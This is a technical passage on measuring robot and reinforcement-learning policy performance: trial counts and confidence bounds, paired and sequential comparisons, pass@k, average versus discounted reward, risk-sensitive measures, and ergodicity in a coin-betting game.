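The 3 in the approximate bound 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 100 trials without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the robot fails at most about 3% of the time. After 50, the bound is about 6%, so a robot making 1,000 deliveries a day could still fail 60 times a day. The approximation is slightly too high for small n. For ten trials without a failure, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

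This bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is the risk of underestimating the failure rate. The Wilson interval splits that 5% between underestimating and overestimating, so its upper limit after 100 trials without a failure is slightly higher, at 3.7%.

Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in a hundred trials takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a thousand takes about 3,000. If one of n trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

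The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions the evaluator cares about. If the simulator and the policy are both deterministic, 100 runs from the same starting position produce the same episode and count as one trial.

### Comparing two policies

Comparing two policies takes more trials than estimating one success rate, because both rates are uncertain. With equal numbers of trials, the standard error of the difference is about √2 times that of either rate. If each rate has a margin of error of ten points, the difference has a margin of about 14 points, so an observed difference of ten points could be due to chance.

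Suppose policy A succeeds in 14 of 20 trials and policy B in 10 of 20. The gap is 20 percentage points, but a standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.2, meaning that if the policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about one experiment in five.

The experiment was also unlikely to find a difference in the first place. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference is real. If the true rates are 70% and 50%, an experiment with 20 trials per policy has a power of only about 25%. Reaching the customary 80% takes 93 trials per policy. (This matches the number needed for a ten-point margin on a single rate only by coincidence.)

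Low power also makes published positive results less trustworthy, because when most tests miss real differences, false positives make up a larger share of those results. The Toyota team concludes that many robotics papers may be measuring noise, since many of the effects it found took more trials to detect than is standard.

Pairing the trials can reduce the number. The evaluator runs both policies from the same starting conditions and compares the outcomes one by one. Some starting positions are hard for any policy, and pairing stops a run of bad luck with them from counting against only one side. Suppose 50 pairs turn out like this:

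| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 20 | 12 |
| A fails | 3 | 15 |

In 50 paired trials, policy A succeeds in 64% and policy B in 46%. Both succeed or both fail in 35 pairs, which therefore don't show which policy is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 15, of which A won 12. If the policies were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of winning each of these pairs, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. A test that ignored the pairing would give about 7%, above the usual 5% threshold.

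In this example, the Wilson intervals for A (50% to 76%) and B (33% to 60%) overlap. The Toyota team warns against concluding from this overlap that the data cannot separate the policies.

The number of pairs needed depends on how often the policies disagree. Abuelsamen gives the formula

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)]² / δ²,

where δ is the gap between the success rates and d is the share of pairs with different outcomes. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For rates of 50% and 70%:

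| Share of pairs that disagree | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 37 |
| 30% | 57 |
| 40% | 77 |
| 50% | 96 |

If two policies' success rates differ by 20 points, their outcomes must differ in at least 20% of pairs. If the trials in each pair were unrelated, that share would be 50%, and pairing would not reduce the number of trials needed. Abuelsamen assumes a share of 30% and recommends 57 pairs, or 114 trials in total, compared with 186 without pairing. Papers on robot hands do not report the true share, so the number needed in practice may be higher or lower.

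### The Toyota protocol

The Toyota team used paired trials to test whether robots learn better after training on many tasks. It took a policy trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, trained it further on a single task, and compared it with a policy that had learned only that task. Every real-robot comparison used 50 trials per task, policy and condition, while simulated comparisons normally used 200.

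The team grouped the real trials into bundles. In each bundle, every policy attempted the same starting arrangement of objects once, in random order so that a gradual change, such as in the lighting, would not always affect the same policy. Between attempts, the operator restored the arrangement by matching the live camera picture to a stored image. The operator did not know which policy was running, and so could not favour one when setting up the table or judging the result.

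People also make mistakes in scoring. A second group checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials and disagreed with the first group about success in 2.3% of them.

Comparing several policies also raises the risk of false alarms, because k policies give k(k − 1)/2 pairs to test. Five policies need ten tests. The team used the Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter, to keep the total risk of a false alarm within each task at 5%. The team states that it did not correct across tasks, so a false difference on one of the 16 simulated tasks would not be surprising.

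The broadly trained policy did better on average across tasks than the single-task policy, both in simulation and on real robots. But success rates distinguished the policies on only two of five long real-world tasks, such as coring and slicing an apple, even with 50 trials each. The team also counted the intermediate steps each robot completed, and by that measure the broadly trained policy was significantly better on four of the five.

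These results describe the particular policies that the team trained, not what a second training run would give.

### Stopping early and giving partial credit

Fixing the number of trials in advance wastes trials when one policy is obviously better. But an evaluator who runs an ordinary significance test after every trial, and stops at the first significant result, will find false differences far too often. Even testing at just five evenly spaced points raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

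Sequential tests allow repeated looks without this problem. N-SCORE, the method of Snyder and colleagues, works like a series of bets that the new policy is better than the old one. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1. After each pair of trials, the stake is multiplied by

1 + ξ(r_new − r_old),

where r_new and r_old are the two policies' scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and ξ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. The method chooses ξ from the earlier results, before it sees the next pair. If the stake ever reaches 20, the evaluator stops and declares the new policy better.

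With yes-or-no scores and ξ fixed at 0.5, a win for the new policy multiplies the stake by 1.5, a loss halves it and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight wins without a loss raise the stake from 1 to 25.6, which passes the threshold of 20 for stopping. If the new policy is no better, the stake does not grow on average, whatever the bets. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the evaluator checks the results.

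A test that allows stopping at any time needs stronger evidence to find a difference than one with a fixed number of trials. In the 50-pair example above, A's 12 wins and 3 losses would leave the stake at about 16, short of the threshold, although McNemar's test found a significant difference. Snyder and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are stricter than they need to be. For yes-or-no results, they found an earlier method, STEP, more efficient.

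*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), which introduced STEP, also shows that comparing policies with similar success rates still takes many trials, even when the test can stop early. One of its comparisons took about ten times as many trials as robotics papers normally run.

Snyder and colleagues tested their method on existing evaluation data from over 4,500 real-robot trials and 2,000 simulated ones. The data included ten comparisons from the Toyota study, five in simulation and five on real robots. They replayed the recorded trials in sequence and noted when each test would have stopped. They did this once scoring each trial as a success or failure, and once giving partial credit for the share of six to eight equally weighted steps that the robot completed.

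| Task | Trials per policy, success only (STEP) | Trials per policy, partial credit (N-SCORE) |
|---|---|---|
| Put away fruit (simulated) | 40 | 10 |
| Dump vegetables (simulated) | 154 | 38 |
| Set up breakfast (real) | 15 | 12 |
| Clear counter (real) | 23 | 16 |
| Cut apple (real) | no decision in 50 | 29 |
| Install bike rotor (real) | no decision in 50 | no decision in 50 |

Across the five simulated tasks, the full test used 2,000 trials. STEP would have used 1,280, and N-SCORE with partial credit would have used 598, 70% fewer than the full test. On the real robots, the totals were 500 for the full test, 376 for STEP and 286 for N-SCORE with partial credit, 43% fewer than the full test.

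Most of that improvement comes from the partial-credit scores, not the new test. With the same scores, an older sequential method, WSR, needed 604 simulated trials and 260 real ones, which makes it slightly better than N-SCORE on the real robots. N-SCORE did better in other comparisons. In crowd-sourced trials of four robot policies, it separated all four after 1,419 trials, while WSR used 1,881 and still could not separate two of them.

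The method also works on returns, once the evaluator rescales them to between 0 and 1. Snyder and colleagues compared policies trained with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on simulated control tasks. Telling apart two policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, took 8 episodes per policy. On a balancing task where two policies performed similarly and their returns varied widely, N-SCORE needed 267 episodes per policy and WSR needed 677.

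Partial credit makes tests faster, but it changes what they measure. Suppose a task has five steps. Policy A completes all five half the time and otherwise does nothing, while policy B always completes four and never the fifth. A's success rate is 50% and B's is 0%, but B has the higher average partial score, 0.8 against 0.5. A partial-credit test with enough trials would correctly show that B makes more progress on average, but someone who needed the task finished would still choose A.

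A partial score also depends on the weight given to each step. With equal weights, picking up a knife counts as much as slicing an apple. In an example that Abuelsamen takes from Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a robot picked up a spatula and flipped a pancake in every attempt, yet its overall success rate was below 20%. Its partial score would depend on how much of the task the evaluator thinks the flip represents. Snyder and colleagues used weights that the Toyota team had fixed before testing, which at least prevents anyone from choosing them to favour a policy.

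A sequential test also shows less about the size of a difference than about its direction. If an evaluator stops because the results look good, the measured success rate tends to be too high, and an ordinary Wilson interval around it no longer has 95% coverage. Abuelsamen advises reporting a confidence sequence instead, a wider interval that remains valid no matter when the test stops.

### Repeated attempts by language models

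A language model trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems or write programs is also a policy, and each attempt at a problem is an episode. Attempts cost far less than robot trials, so evaluators often give the model several tries at each problem. If the model solves a problem with probability p and makes k independent attempts, then

- the probability of at least one success, often written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ;
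- the probability that all k succeed, often written pass^k, is pᵏ.

If a model succeeds on 70% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts and a 24% chance of succeeding in all four. A report could give either figure as the model's success rate over four attempts.

At least one success in k attempts is the relevant measure when something reliable, such as a program that checks proofs, can pick out the right answer. Success in all k attempts matters when every attempt has consequences. For example, an assistant that changes customers' bookings cannot make several different changes and let someone choose the correct one afterwards.

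The figures of 99% and 24% hold only if every problem has the same 70% success rate, which is rare in real tasks. In the robot tests by Yang and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in 28% of episodes over the whole benchmark, but in 85% or more on two easy tasks under every change of lighting or background. Such differences greatly affect the results of repeated attempts. All three sets of problems below have an average success rate of 70%.

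| Success rates of the problems | At least one of 4 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All at 70% | 99% | 24% |
| Half at 100%, half at 40% | 94% | 51% |
| 70% at 100%, 30% at 0% | 70% | 70% |

In the last row, extra attempts change nothing because the model always solves some problems and never solves the others. In general, putting the average success rate into the formulas overstates the chance of at least one success and understates the chance that all attempts succeed. An evaluator has to calculate these chances for each problem and then average them across problems.

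The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose model A always solves 7 of 10 problems and never solves the other 3, while model B solves each of the 10 with probability 60%.

| | One attempt | At least one of 4 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model B | 60% | 97% | 13% |

Suppose B were the model before a round of training and A the model after it. The training would have improved the single-attempt score and made the model far more consistent, but the model could no longer solve three problems that it used to solve within a few tries. A report giving only the first column would show just the ten-point gain in the single-attempt score.

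Suppose a model succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts at a single problem, and the evaluator wants to estimate the probability that 4 attempts all succeed. Raising the observed 70% to the fourth power gives 24%, but this method is too high on average, because chance overestimates of the success rate raise the result by more than underestimates lower it. The unbiased method is to count the ways of choosing 4 of the 10 attempts and find the fraction that contain only successes, which is 35 out of 210, or 17%. The same method can estimate the probability of at least one success in 4 attempts. Since only 3 of the 10 attempts failed, every choice of 4 includes a success, so the estimate is 100%.

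That 100% does not mean the model will always succeed within four tries. If its true success rate were 70% per attempt, all four would still fail about once in 120 sets of four. More attempts would improve the estimate for this problem but would not make up for having too few problems. For predicting how the model will do on new problems, 100 problems with ten attempts each are still a sample of 100.

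## Average reward per step in tasks without a natural end

Return adds up the rewards in an episode, but some tasks have no episodes. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) give as examples routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock and controlling the temperature of a data centre. In such continuing tasks, a policy that earns 2 per step and one that earns 1 per step both have an infinite undiscounted return. Average reward distinguishes them because it divides the total by the number of steps.

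### When the average depends on the starting state

Average reward is a limit as the number of steps grows, and its value can depend on where the agent starts.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 on every step it works and 0 on every step it charges. After a working step, it charges on the next step with probability 10%. After a charging step, it returns to work with probability 30%. In the long run it starts charging as often as it stops, so 0.1 × (share of time working) = 0.3 × (share of time charging). It therefore works 75% of the time, and its average reward is 0.75 per step. In general, a policy's average reward is the average of the rewards in each state, weighted by the share of time the policy spends there.

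The limit does not always exist, as *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) notes. If the robot alternated between work and idleness, with each stretch ten times as long as the last, its average reward would keep rising and falling without settling. The limit always exists if the environment has finitely many states and the policy does not change over time.

The starting state doesn't affect the average reward if the policy always ends up in the same group of states and keeps returning to all of them. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, call such a group a recurrent class. The delivery robot has only one, so its average is 0.75 whether it starts at work or at the charger. A robot that can never leave the building it starts in might average 0.75 in one building and 0.5 in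 another. If the building is chosen at random, the expected average may not equal the average from any single run.

### The link to discounted return

A reward of 1 on every step has a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying a discounted return by 1 − γ puts it on a per-step scale. For the delivery robot, this gives:

| Discount factor | Starting at work | Starting at the charger |
|---|---|---|
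| 0.9 | 0.804 | 0.587 |
| 0.99 | 0.756 | 0.732 |
| 0.999 | 0.751 | 0.748 |

As γ approaches 1, both columns approach the average reward of 0.75. In the long run, the robot spends 75% of its time at work and 25% at the charger, and weighting the two columns by those shares gives exactly 0.75 at every γ. This is because, if the starting state is drawn according to these shares, the expected reward is 0.75 on every step, so it doesn't matter how much weight each step gets.

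An agent trained with a discount factor does not always maximise average reward. Naik and colleagues show this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between two loops. The left loop gives +1 immediately and the right loop gives +2 after five steps. If both loops take five steps, going right earns more on average, 0.4 per step against 0.2. But common algorithms choose the action with the higher discounted return from the current state, and when γ is below about 0.84, that action is going left.

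### The case against discounting in continuing tasks

Naik and colleagues make the stronger claim that discounting cannot define the best policy in a large continuing task. By the usual definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted return from any state. Suppose policy A has a discounted return of 10 from state X and 2 from state Y, while policy B has 6 and 7. Neither is better in both states. An agent with a separate table entry for each state could follow A in X and B in Y, and would do at least as well as both. Large tasks have too many states for a table, so designers use neural networks, which cannot represent every policy. If the network can represent only A and B, neither is optimal by this definition.

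Ranking the policies requires a single number for each, so we have to decide how much weight each state gets. Naik and colleagues consider weighting states by how often the policy visits them, but by the exact relation above, this gives the average reward multiplied by a constant. Letting γ approach 1 also leads to average reward. Weighting states by where the agent starts gives a different measure, but they reject it because it puts too much emphasis on the early part of a task that never ends, in states the agent may never see again.

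Discounted return can rank any two policies, so that last objection concerns what the measure is for. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses it as the objective. Discounted return also suits tasks in which early rewards really are worth more. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of a robot that someone may shut down at any time. If the chance of shutdown is 1% per step whatever the robot does, its expected total reward before shutdown equals its discounted return at γ = 0.99.

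Another reply is to use a very high discount factor, because average reward also has a critical discount factor, above which a policy that maximizes discounted return also maximizes average reward, at least in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Naik and colleagues answer that nobody knows this critical value in advance, because it depends on how long actions take to have consequences, and that training becomes less stable as the discount factor approaches 1. According to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), high discount factors work particularly well when the best action is much better than the alternatives.

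Experiments suggest that discounting can work but that the discount factor needs tuning. In *RVI-SAC*, Hisaki and Ono (2024) compared soft actor-critic (SAC) at several discount factors with their own average-reward version, using six simulated robots and ten seeds. SAC did best with a discount factor of 0.999 on Swimmer and 0.99 on the other five robots. The average-reward version did at least as well as the best-tuned SAC on every robot except HalfCheetah.

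An evaluator can accept the case for average reward as a measure and still train agents with discounting.

### Restarting the finish-or-crash task

Average reward applies to a task with episodes only if the task restarts each time it ends, as in the five-cell example. Otherwise the agent earns nothing after the first episode, so every policy has a long-run average of zero.

In the finish-or-crash task, crashing has a return of −2 over 2 steps, which is higher than the return of −5 over 15 steps for finishing. If the task restarts immediately, the finishing policy averages −5/15 ≈ −0.33 per step and the crashing policy averages −2/2 = −1, so finishing is better on average reward. Crashing early no longer avoids the penalty of −1 per step, because the next episode begins at once.

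Adding a constant to every reward raises both averages by that constant. If the constant is 1, they become 0.67 and 0, and the gap is still 0.67. Average reward therefore avoids the problem that a constant offset causes for return when episodes differ in length.

The reversal depends on how long a restart takes. If each restart took 7 steps with no reward, the finishing policy would average −5/22 ≈ −0.227 and the crashing policy −2/9 ≈ −0.222. Crashing would be slightly better again because the agent would avoid the penalty during the restart. To prevent this, an evaluator has to penalize the restart, either at each step or all at once.

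### Averaging the rates of episodes

A common mistake is to compute a rate for each episode and then average the rates. Suppose a policy produces two kinds of episode equally often. One lasts 10 steps and has a return of 10, a rate of 1 per step. The other lasts 90 steps and has a return of 9, a rate of 0.1. The mean of the two rates is 0.55. But one episode of each kind gives a total reward of 19 over 100 steps, so the long-run average reward is 0.19 per step.

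The mean of the rates gives both kinds of episode equal weight, although the policy spends 90% of its time in the slow kind. The correct formula, when the task restarts after each episode, is

average reward = E[G] / E[T],

the expected return divided by the expected episode length. The error can change which policy looks better. A policy that earns 0.3 on every step loses to this one by the mean of the rates, 0.3 to 0.55, but wins by the long-run average, 0.3 to 0.19.

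The same is true of speeds. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of driving a fixed distance at 20 km/h and then the same distance at 40 km/h. The average speed is about 27 km/h, not 30, because the slow half takes twice as long. This is the harmonic mean of the two speeds, which is the correct average because the distances are equal. In the example above, the returns are unequal (10 and 9), so the harmonic mean of the rates gives 0.18 instead of the correct 0.19. Shtossel and colleagues recommend a modified harmonic mean for tracking rewards and durations that drift over time. When these are stable, dividing total reward by total time gives the right answer.

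### Robots that fall and start again

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested how standard discounted algorithms perform when average reward is the measure. They turned existing benchmarks into 21 continuing tasks:

- five simulated robot tasks with no resets at all;
- five in which the robot returns to its starting state when it falls or flips over, with a penalty of 10;
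- the same five robots with resets under the agent's control;
- six Atari games that restart when the player has lost every life, with a penalty of 1 per life.

The robot experiments used DDPG, TD3, SAC and proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the Atari experiments used DQN, SAC and PPO. Each combination had ten training runs, of 3 million steps for the robots and 5 million for the games.

Without resets, none of the algorithms learned a reasonable policy in most runs on three of the five tasks. Wan and colleagues then added random resets, with a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 per step, and reported the best of three settings. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, SAC's lead over a random policy roughly tripled with resets. Resets helped by freeing stuck agents and by keeping agents near familiar states. In one Swimmer run without resets, a joint angle drifted to −50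 radians, about eight full turns, so the agent kept receiving values that were new to it.

For the tasks with automatic resets, Wan and colleagues also trained policies on an episodic version, in which the agent maximises reward only up to the next reset. They then ran both kinds of policy for 10,000 steps in the continuing task. These are the results for SAC, with the penalty for resets included in the average reward:

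| Robot | Average reward, continuing | Average reward, episodic | Resets, continuing | Resets, episodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13.07 | 8.57 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| Ant | 7.22 | 4.75 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Hopper | 4.20 | 3.96 | 52.3 | 11.0 |
| Humanoid | 8.01 | 6.16 | 163.5 | 1.4 |
| Walker2d | 5.79 | 5.01 | 91.1 | 23.9 |

Across all four algorithms, the policies trained on the continuing task had the higher mean reward in 16 of 20 comparisons. On Atari, they did in 17 of 18. Wan and colleagues suggest that these policies act more aggressively because they gain more reward than they lose through more frequent resets. This explanation fits Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d, where the continuing policies had more resets in 11 of 12 comparisons, but not HalfCheetah, where they had fewer resets with every algorithm.

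Humanoid's survival bonus of 5 points per step probably explains part of its result. In the episodic version, the robot stops collecting the bonus when it falls. In the continuing version, it is upright again on the next step, so the bonus becomes almost a constant offset, which doesn't change how policies rank by average reward. The 10-point penalty for falling cancels only two steps of the bonus.

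### Whether the higher rate is better

The continuing Humanoid policy falls about once every 61 steps, and the episodic one about once every 7,000. Over 10,000 steps, the continuing policy collects about 20,100 more reward before penalties but falls 162 more times. Its average reward is therefore higher as long as the penalty for each fall is less than about 124 points.

A fall also takes no time in this experiment. If each fall were followed by 19 steps without reward, the episodic policy would have the higher average even at a penalty of 10. A Humanoid step simulates 0.015 seconds, so 19 steps are about 0.3 seconds, and picking up a real robot would take longer than that. The higher average is a good reason to prefer the continuing policy in a simulator, where resets take no time and falls do no damage, but not on a machine that can break.

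Wan and colleagues also trained new policies with a reset cost of either 1 or 100. To compare them fairly, they left the cost out of the reported averages. Some of the results were:

| Algorithm and robot | Average reward, cost 1 | Average reward, cost 100 | Resets, cost 1 | Resets, cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, Humanoid | 7.64 | 7.61 | 215.3 | 2.2 |
| TD3, Humanoid | 6.21 | 7.78 | 274.6 | 5.5 |
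| PPO, Humanoid | 7.66 | 6.28 | 201.7 | 111.8 |
| DDPG, Ant | 7.13 | 4.60 | 21.0 | 29.3 |

With SAC, raising the penalty removed 99% of the falls and barely changed the average, so a policy can earn a high reward on Humanoid without falling often. The resulting policy averaged 7.61, against 6.16 for the episodic policy in the earlier test, with nearly as few falls. The higher penalty raised TD3's average but lowered PPO's on Humanoid. On Ant, it lowered DDPG's average without reducing the number of resets.

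In training, the reset cost is a setting to tune, and the best value varies. Hisaki and Ono tried fixed costs of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500 on Ant, and 10 worked best, although earlier work had used 100. Adamczyk and colleagues instead tie the cost to the rewards the agent is currently earning, and say that even how to define an optimal reset cost is an open question. In evaluation, the reset cost should match the user's actual loss from a reset, and it must be the same for every policy.

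Users who can't decide how heavily to penalize a fall may still know how many falls they can accept. Hisaki and Ono let them set a limit on how often resets occur, and the algorithm adjusts the reset penalty during training to meet it. With a limit of one reset per 1,000 steps, SAC's continuing Humanoid policy from the first table would fail and its episodic policy would pass.

Letting the agent choose when to reset did not reliably help. Results were often similar to those with automatic resets, but every algorithm did considerably worse on Humanoid, where DDPG's policies reset on almost a third of all steps.

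Wan and colleagues also found that adding a constant to every reward can ruin training, even though it doesn't change how fixed policies rank. When they added 100, SAC's Humanoid policy ended up worse than a random one when both were scored without the added 100. The agent has to learn small differences between states, and the large constant obscures them. Reward centering, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward during training, almost entirely removed the problem.

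### One-off losses, slow starts and unequal steps

A one-time loss has no effect on long-run average reward. If a robot destroys equipment worth 1,000 points on its first day and then earns 1 per step forever, its average reward is 1, the same as if it had destroyed nothing. Doing nothing useful for the first 10,000 steps does not lower a policy's average either.

Dewanto and Gallagher describe a second quantity, the bias, that captures these differences. For γ close to 1, the discounted return from state s is approximately

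r̄ / (1 − γ) + h(s),

where r̄ is the average reward and h(s) is the bias, the total amount by which rewards exceed or fall short of the long-run average when the agent starts in s. For the delivery robot, the bias is 2.5 points lower at the charger than at work, so starting there costs 2.5 points in total, however long the robot runs. Comparing biases can break a tie between policies with the same average reward.

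The policy with the higher long-run average reward can be the worse choice if the user will replace the robot early. Suppose one policy loses 1,000 at the start and then earns 1.1 per step, while another earns 1 per step with no loss. The first has the higher average, but its total reward is lower until step 10,000.

An event that is very unlikely at any given step can also determine the long-run average. Hopper cannot stand up after a fall. Without resets, a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of falling at each step will eventually fall, and its average reward will be whatever it earns per step lying on the ground, no matter how long it hopped well beforehand. Wan and colleagues therefore built their tasks without resets using only environments in which the agent can recover.

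Average reward per step also treats every step as equally long. Suppose one action earns 6 points in 2 seconds and another earns 10 points in 5 seconds. The second earns more per step, but the first earns 3 points per second and the second only 2. For tasks where actions take different amounts of time, Shtossel and colleagues define the reward rate as the long-run total reward divided by total time. The same issue arises in Atari games, where the frame skip sets the length of a step. If two agents score the same number of points per minute, an agent that chooses an action every 16 frames has four times the average reward per step of one that chooses every 4 frames.

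## Why the average can describe no typical episode

The same policy can earn very different returns from one episode to the next because starting states differ, chance events occur, and some policies choose their actions partly at random. Expected return and average reward both reduce these different outcomes to a mean, and sometimes hardly any episode is close to it.

### Quantiles and the worst episodes

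*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) argues for modelling the whole distribution of an agent's return, which gives the probability of each possible return. The usual approach models only the mean. The distribution's 10% quantile is the return that the worst 10% of episodes do not exceed, and its 50% quantile is the median. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean return of the worst episodes, such as the worst 20%.

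Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, imagine two breakfast-cooking robots with the same expected return. Policy A cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, about once a week. Policy B cooks a decent breakfast every day. Suppose a superb breakfast earns 100, a decent one 85 and a burnt one 0.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85 | 85 |
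| Median | 100 | 85 |
| 10% quantile | 0 | 85 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 25 | 85 |
| Standard deviation | 36 | 0 |
| Median absolute deviation | 0 | 0 |

The CVaR for policy A is 25 because the worst fifth of its breakfasts contains three burnt ones for every superb one.

Flageat and colleagues measure spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the returns from their median. They score a policy by its mean return minus α times its MAD, where the user chooses α. They call this score the lower confidence bound, although it is not a confidence interval and does not tighten as the number of episodes grows.

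They prefer the MAD because a few outliers barely affect it, but here the outliers are the burnt breakfasts. With the numbers above, more than half of policy A's returns equal the median, so its MAD is zero and the two policies tie for any value of α. An evaluator who worries about rare failures needs a measure that responds to them, such as CVaR.

Flageat and colleagues ran each trained policy for 256 episodes to compare SAC and TD3 with evolution strategies, a method that searches by randomly changing a policy's parameters. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with random starting positions, SAC had a mean return of 7,269 and a MAD of 1.7, against 5,306 and 0.31 for evolution strategies. At α = 2,000, evolution strategies scored higher, 4,627 to 3,646. This reversal means little, because few users would give up 2,000 points of return to reduce the MAD by one point.

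Noise in the robot's actions had a larger effect, raising SAC's MAD to 119 while that of evolution strategies was still only 0.87. An α of about 20 would then be enough to reverse the ranking. On HalfCheetah, however, TD3 varied less than evolution strategies under four of the five kinds of noise.

Measuring the worst episodes takes a lot of testing. Even with 256 episodes, the CVaR of the worst 1% is computed from only two or three of them.

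### A mean that grows while the median shrinks

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses a game from *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) in which the mean is an especially poor guide. A player starts with 100 and bets their whole balance on a fair coin in every round. Heads increases the balance by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%. The reward in each round is the amount won or lost, so the player ends with 100 plus the return.

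Each round multiplies the mean by (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so it grows by 5%. In a typical run, heads and tails come up about equally often. One of each multiplies the player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a loss of about 5% per round, since √0.9 ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds, the distribution looks like this:

| Measure | Final amount |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.5 |
| 90% quantile | 126 |
| Mean | 13,150 |
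| 99% quantile | 30,700 |

About 14% of players finish with more than they started with, and about 1% reach the mean.

A test would probably not find the true mean either. More than half of that mean comes from episodes with at least 71 heads, which occur about once in 60,000 episodes. An evaluator who plays 1,000 episodes will almost certainly see none of them and will report a mean that is far too low. The usual confidence interval will not show the error, because it relies on the standard deviation of the same 1,000 episodes.

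### Betting a quarter

If the player bets only a fraction F of the money each round, heads multiplies the total by 1 + 0.5F and tails by 1 − 0.4F. The mean grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05F per round, so the expected return is highest when the player bets everything.

Over a long run, half the tosses are heads, and the logarithm of the player's money grows per round by

g(F) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5F) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4F) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²).

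The expression inside the last logarithm has derivative 0.1 − 0.4F, so long-run growth is largest at F = 1/4, where it is about 0.6% per round. At F = 1/2 long-run growth is zero, and a player who bets more than half their wealth each round loses money in the long run.

| Fraction bet | Mean after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 346 | 186 |
| 1/2 | 1,181 | 100 |
| All | 13,150 | 0.5 |

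Gamblers and investors call this rule the Kelly criterion. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, counts maximising the median among its good properties. One drawback is that it can require extremely large bets when the odds are briefly favourable.

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) trained PPO, a standard algorithm, on this game for 100,000 episodes. They trained one policy on the change in the player's money and another on the change in its logarithm, then ran each policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds.

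| Reward used in training | Median final amount | Mean final amount |
|---|---|---|
| Change in money | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log of money | 5,645 | 15,883 |

The policy trained on money nearly always lost almost everything. It also had the lower mean, although its training was supposed to maximise the mean. When the team ran it a million times, its mean rose to about 48,010, because the larger sample included more of the rare, enormous wins. They did not run the other policy a million times, and its mean might have risen too. That policy was well short of the best possible, since always betting a quarter gives a median of about 49,800 after 1,000 rounds.

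The logarithm works here because gains and losses multiply. For tasks where nobody knows how rewards build up, the same team estimates a suitable transformation from recorded returns. In the coin toss, this gave a median of 17,517. In *Beyond expected value*, Sheng and Baumann (2025) instead train on a weighted mix of the expected return and an estimate of growth over a single run. Baumann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that researchers have so far tried such methods only in fairly simple environments.

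### When one long run matches many runs

An evaluator can average rewards over the steps of one very long run, or across many runs at the same step. A reward process is ergodic if the two averages agree.

Baumann and colleagues prove that the averages agree in the long run, whatever the starting state, under these conditions:

- the environment has finitely many states and actions, and neither its rules nor the policy changes over time;
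- each reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state;
- the policy always ends up in the same recurrent class, the group of states it keeps returning to;
- it does not go round those states in a fixed cycle.

The robot from the discussion of average reward, which switches between work and charging at random, meets all four conditions. Its reward averages 0.75 per step over time. If a large fleet of these robots all start at work, the average reward across the fleet begins at 1 and settles at 0.75. A robot that worked and charged on strictly alternate steps would fail the last condition. Its long-run average would be 0.5, but the average across a fleet that started in the same state would switch between 1 and 0 forever.

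For the two averages to agree at every step, including the first, the starting state must also follow the policy's long-run distribution over states.

The coin toss fails because each reward depends on everything the player has won and lost so far. Including the player's money in the state removes this dependence on history, but the state space is then infinite and the amount never settles into a stable distribution. Average-reward methods do not help, since they also take an expectation across runs before letting time go to infinity.

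Ergodicity can also fail in more ordinary tasks, such as when a robot can never leave the building it starts in. If other agents in the environment are still learning, the same policy may earn less reward next month than it does now.

### The delivery robot

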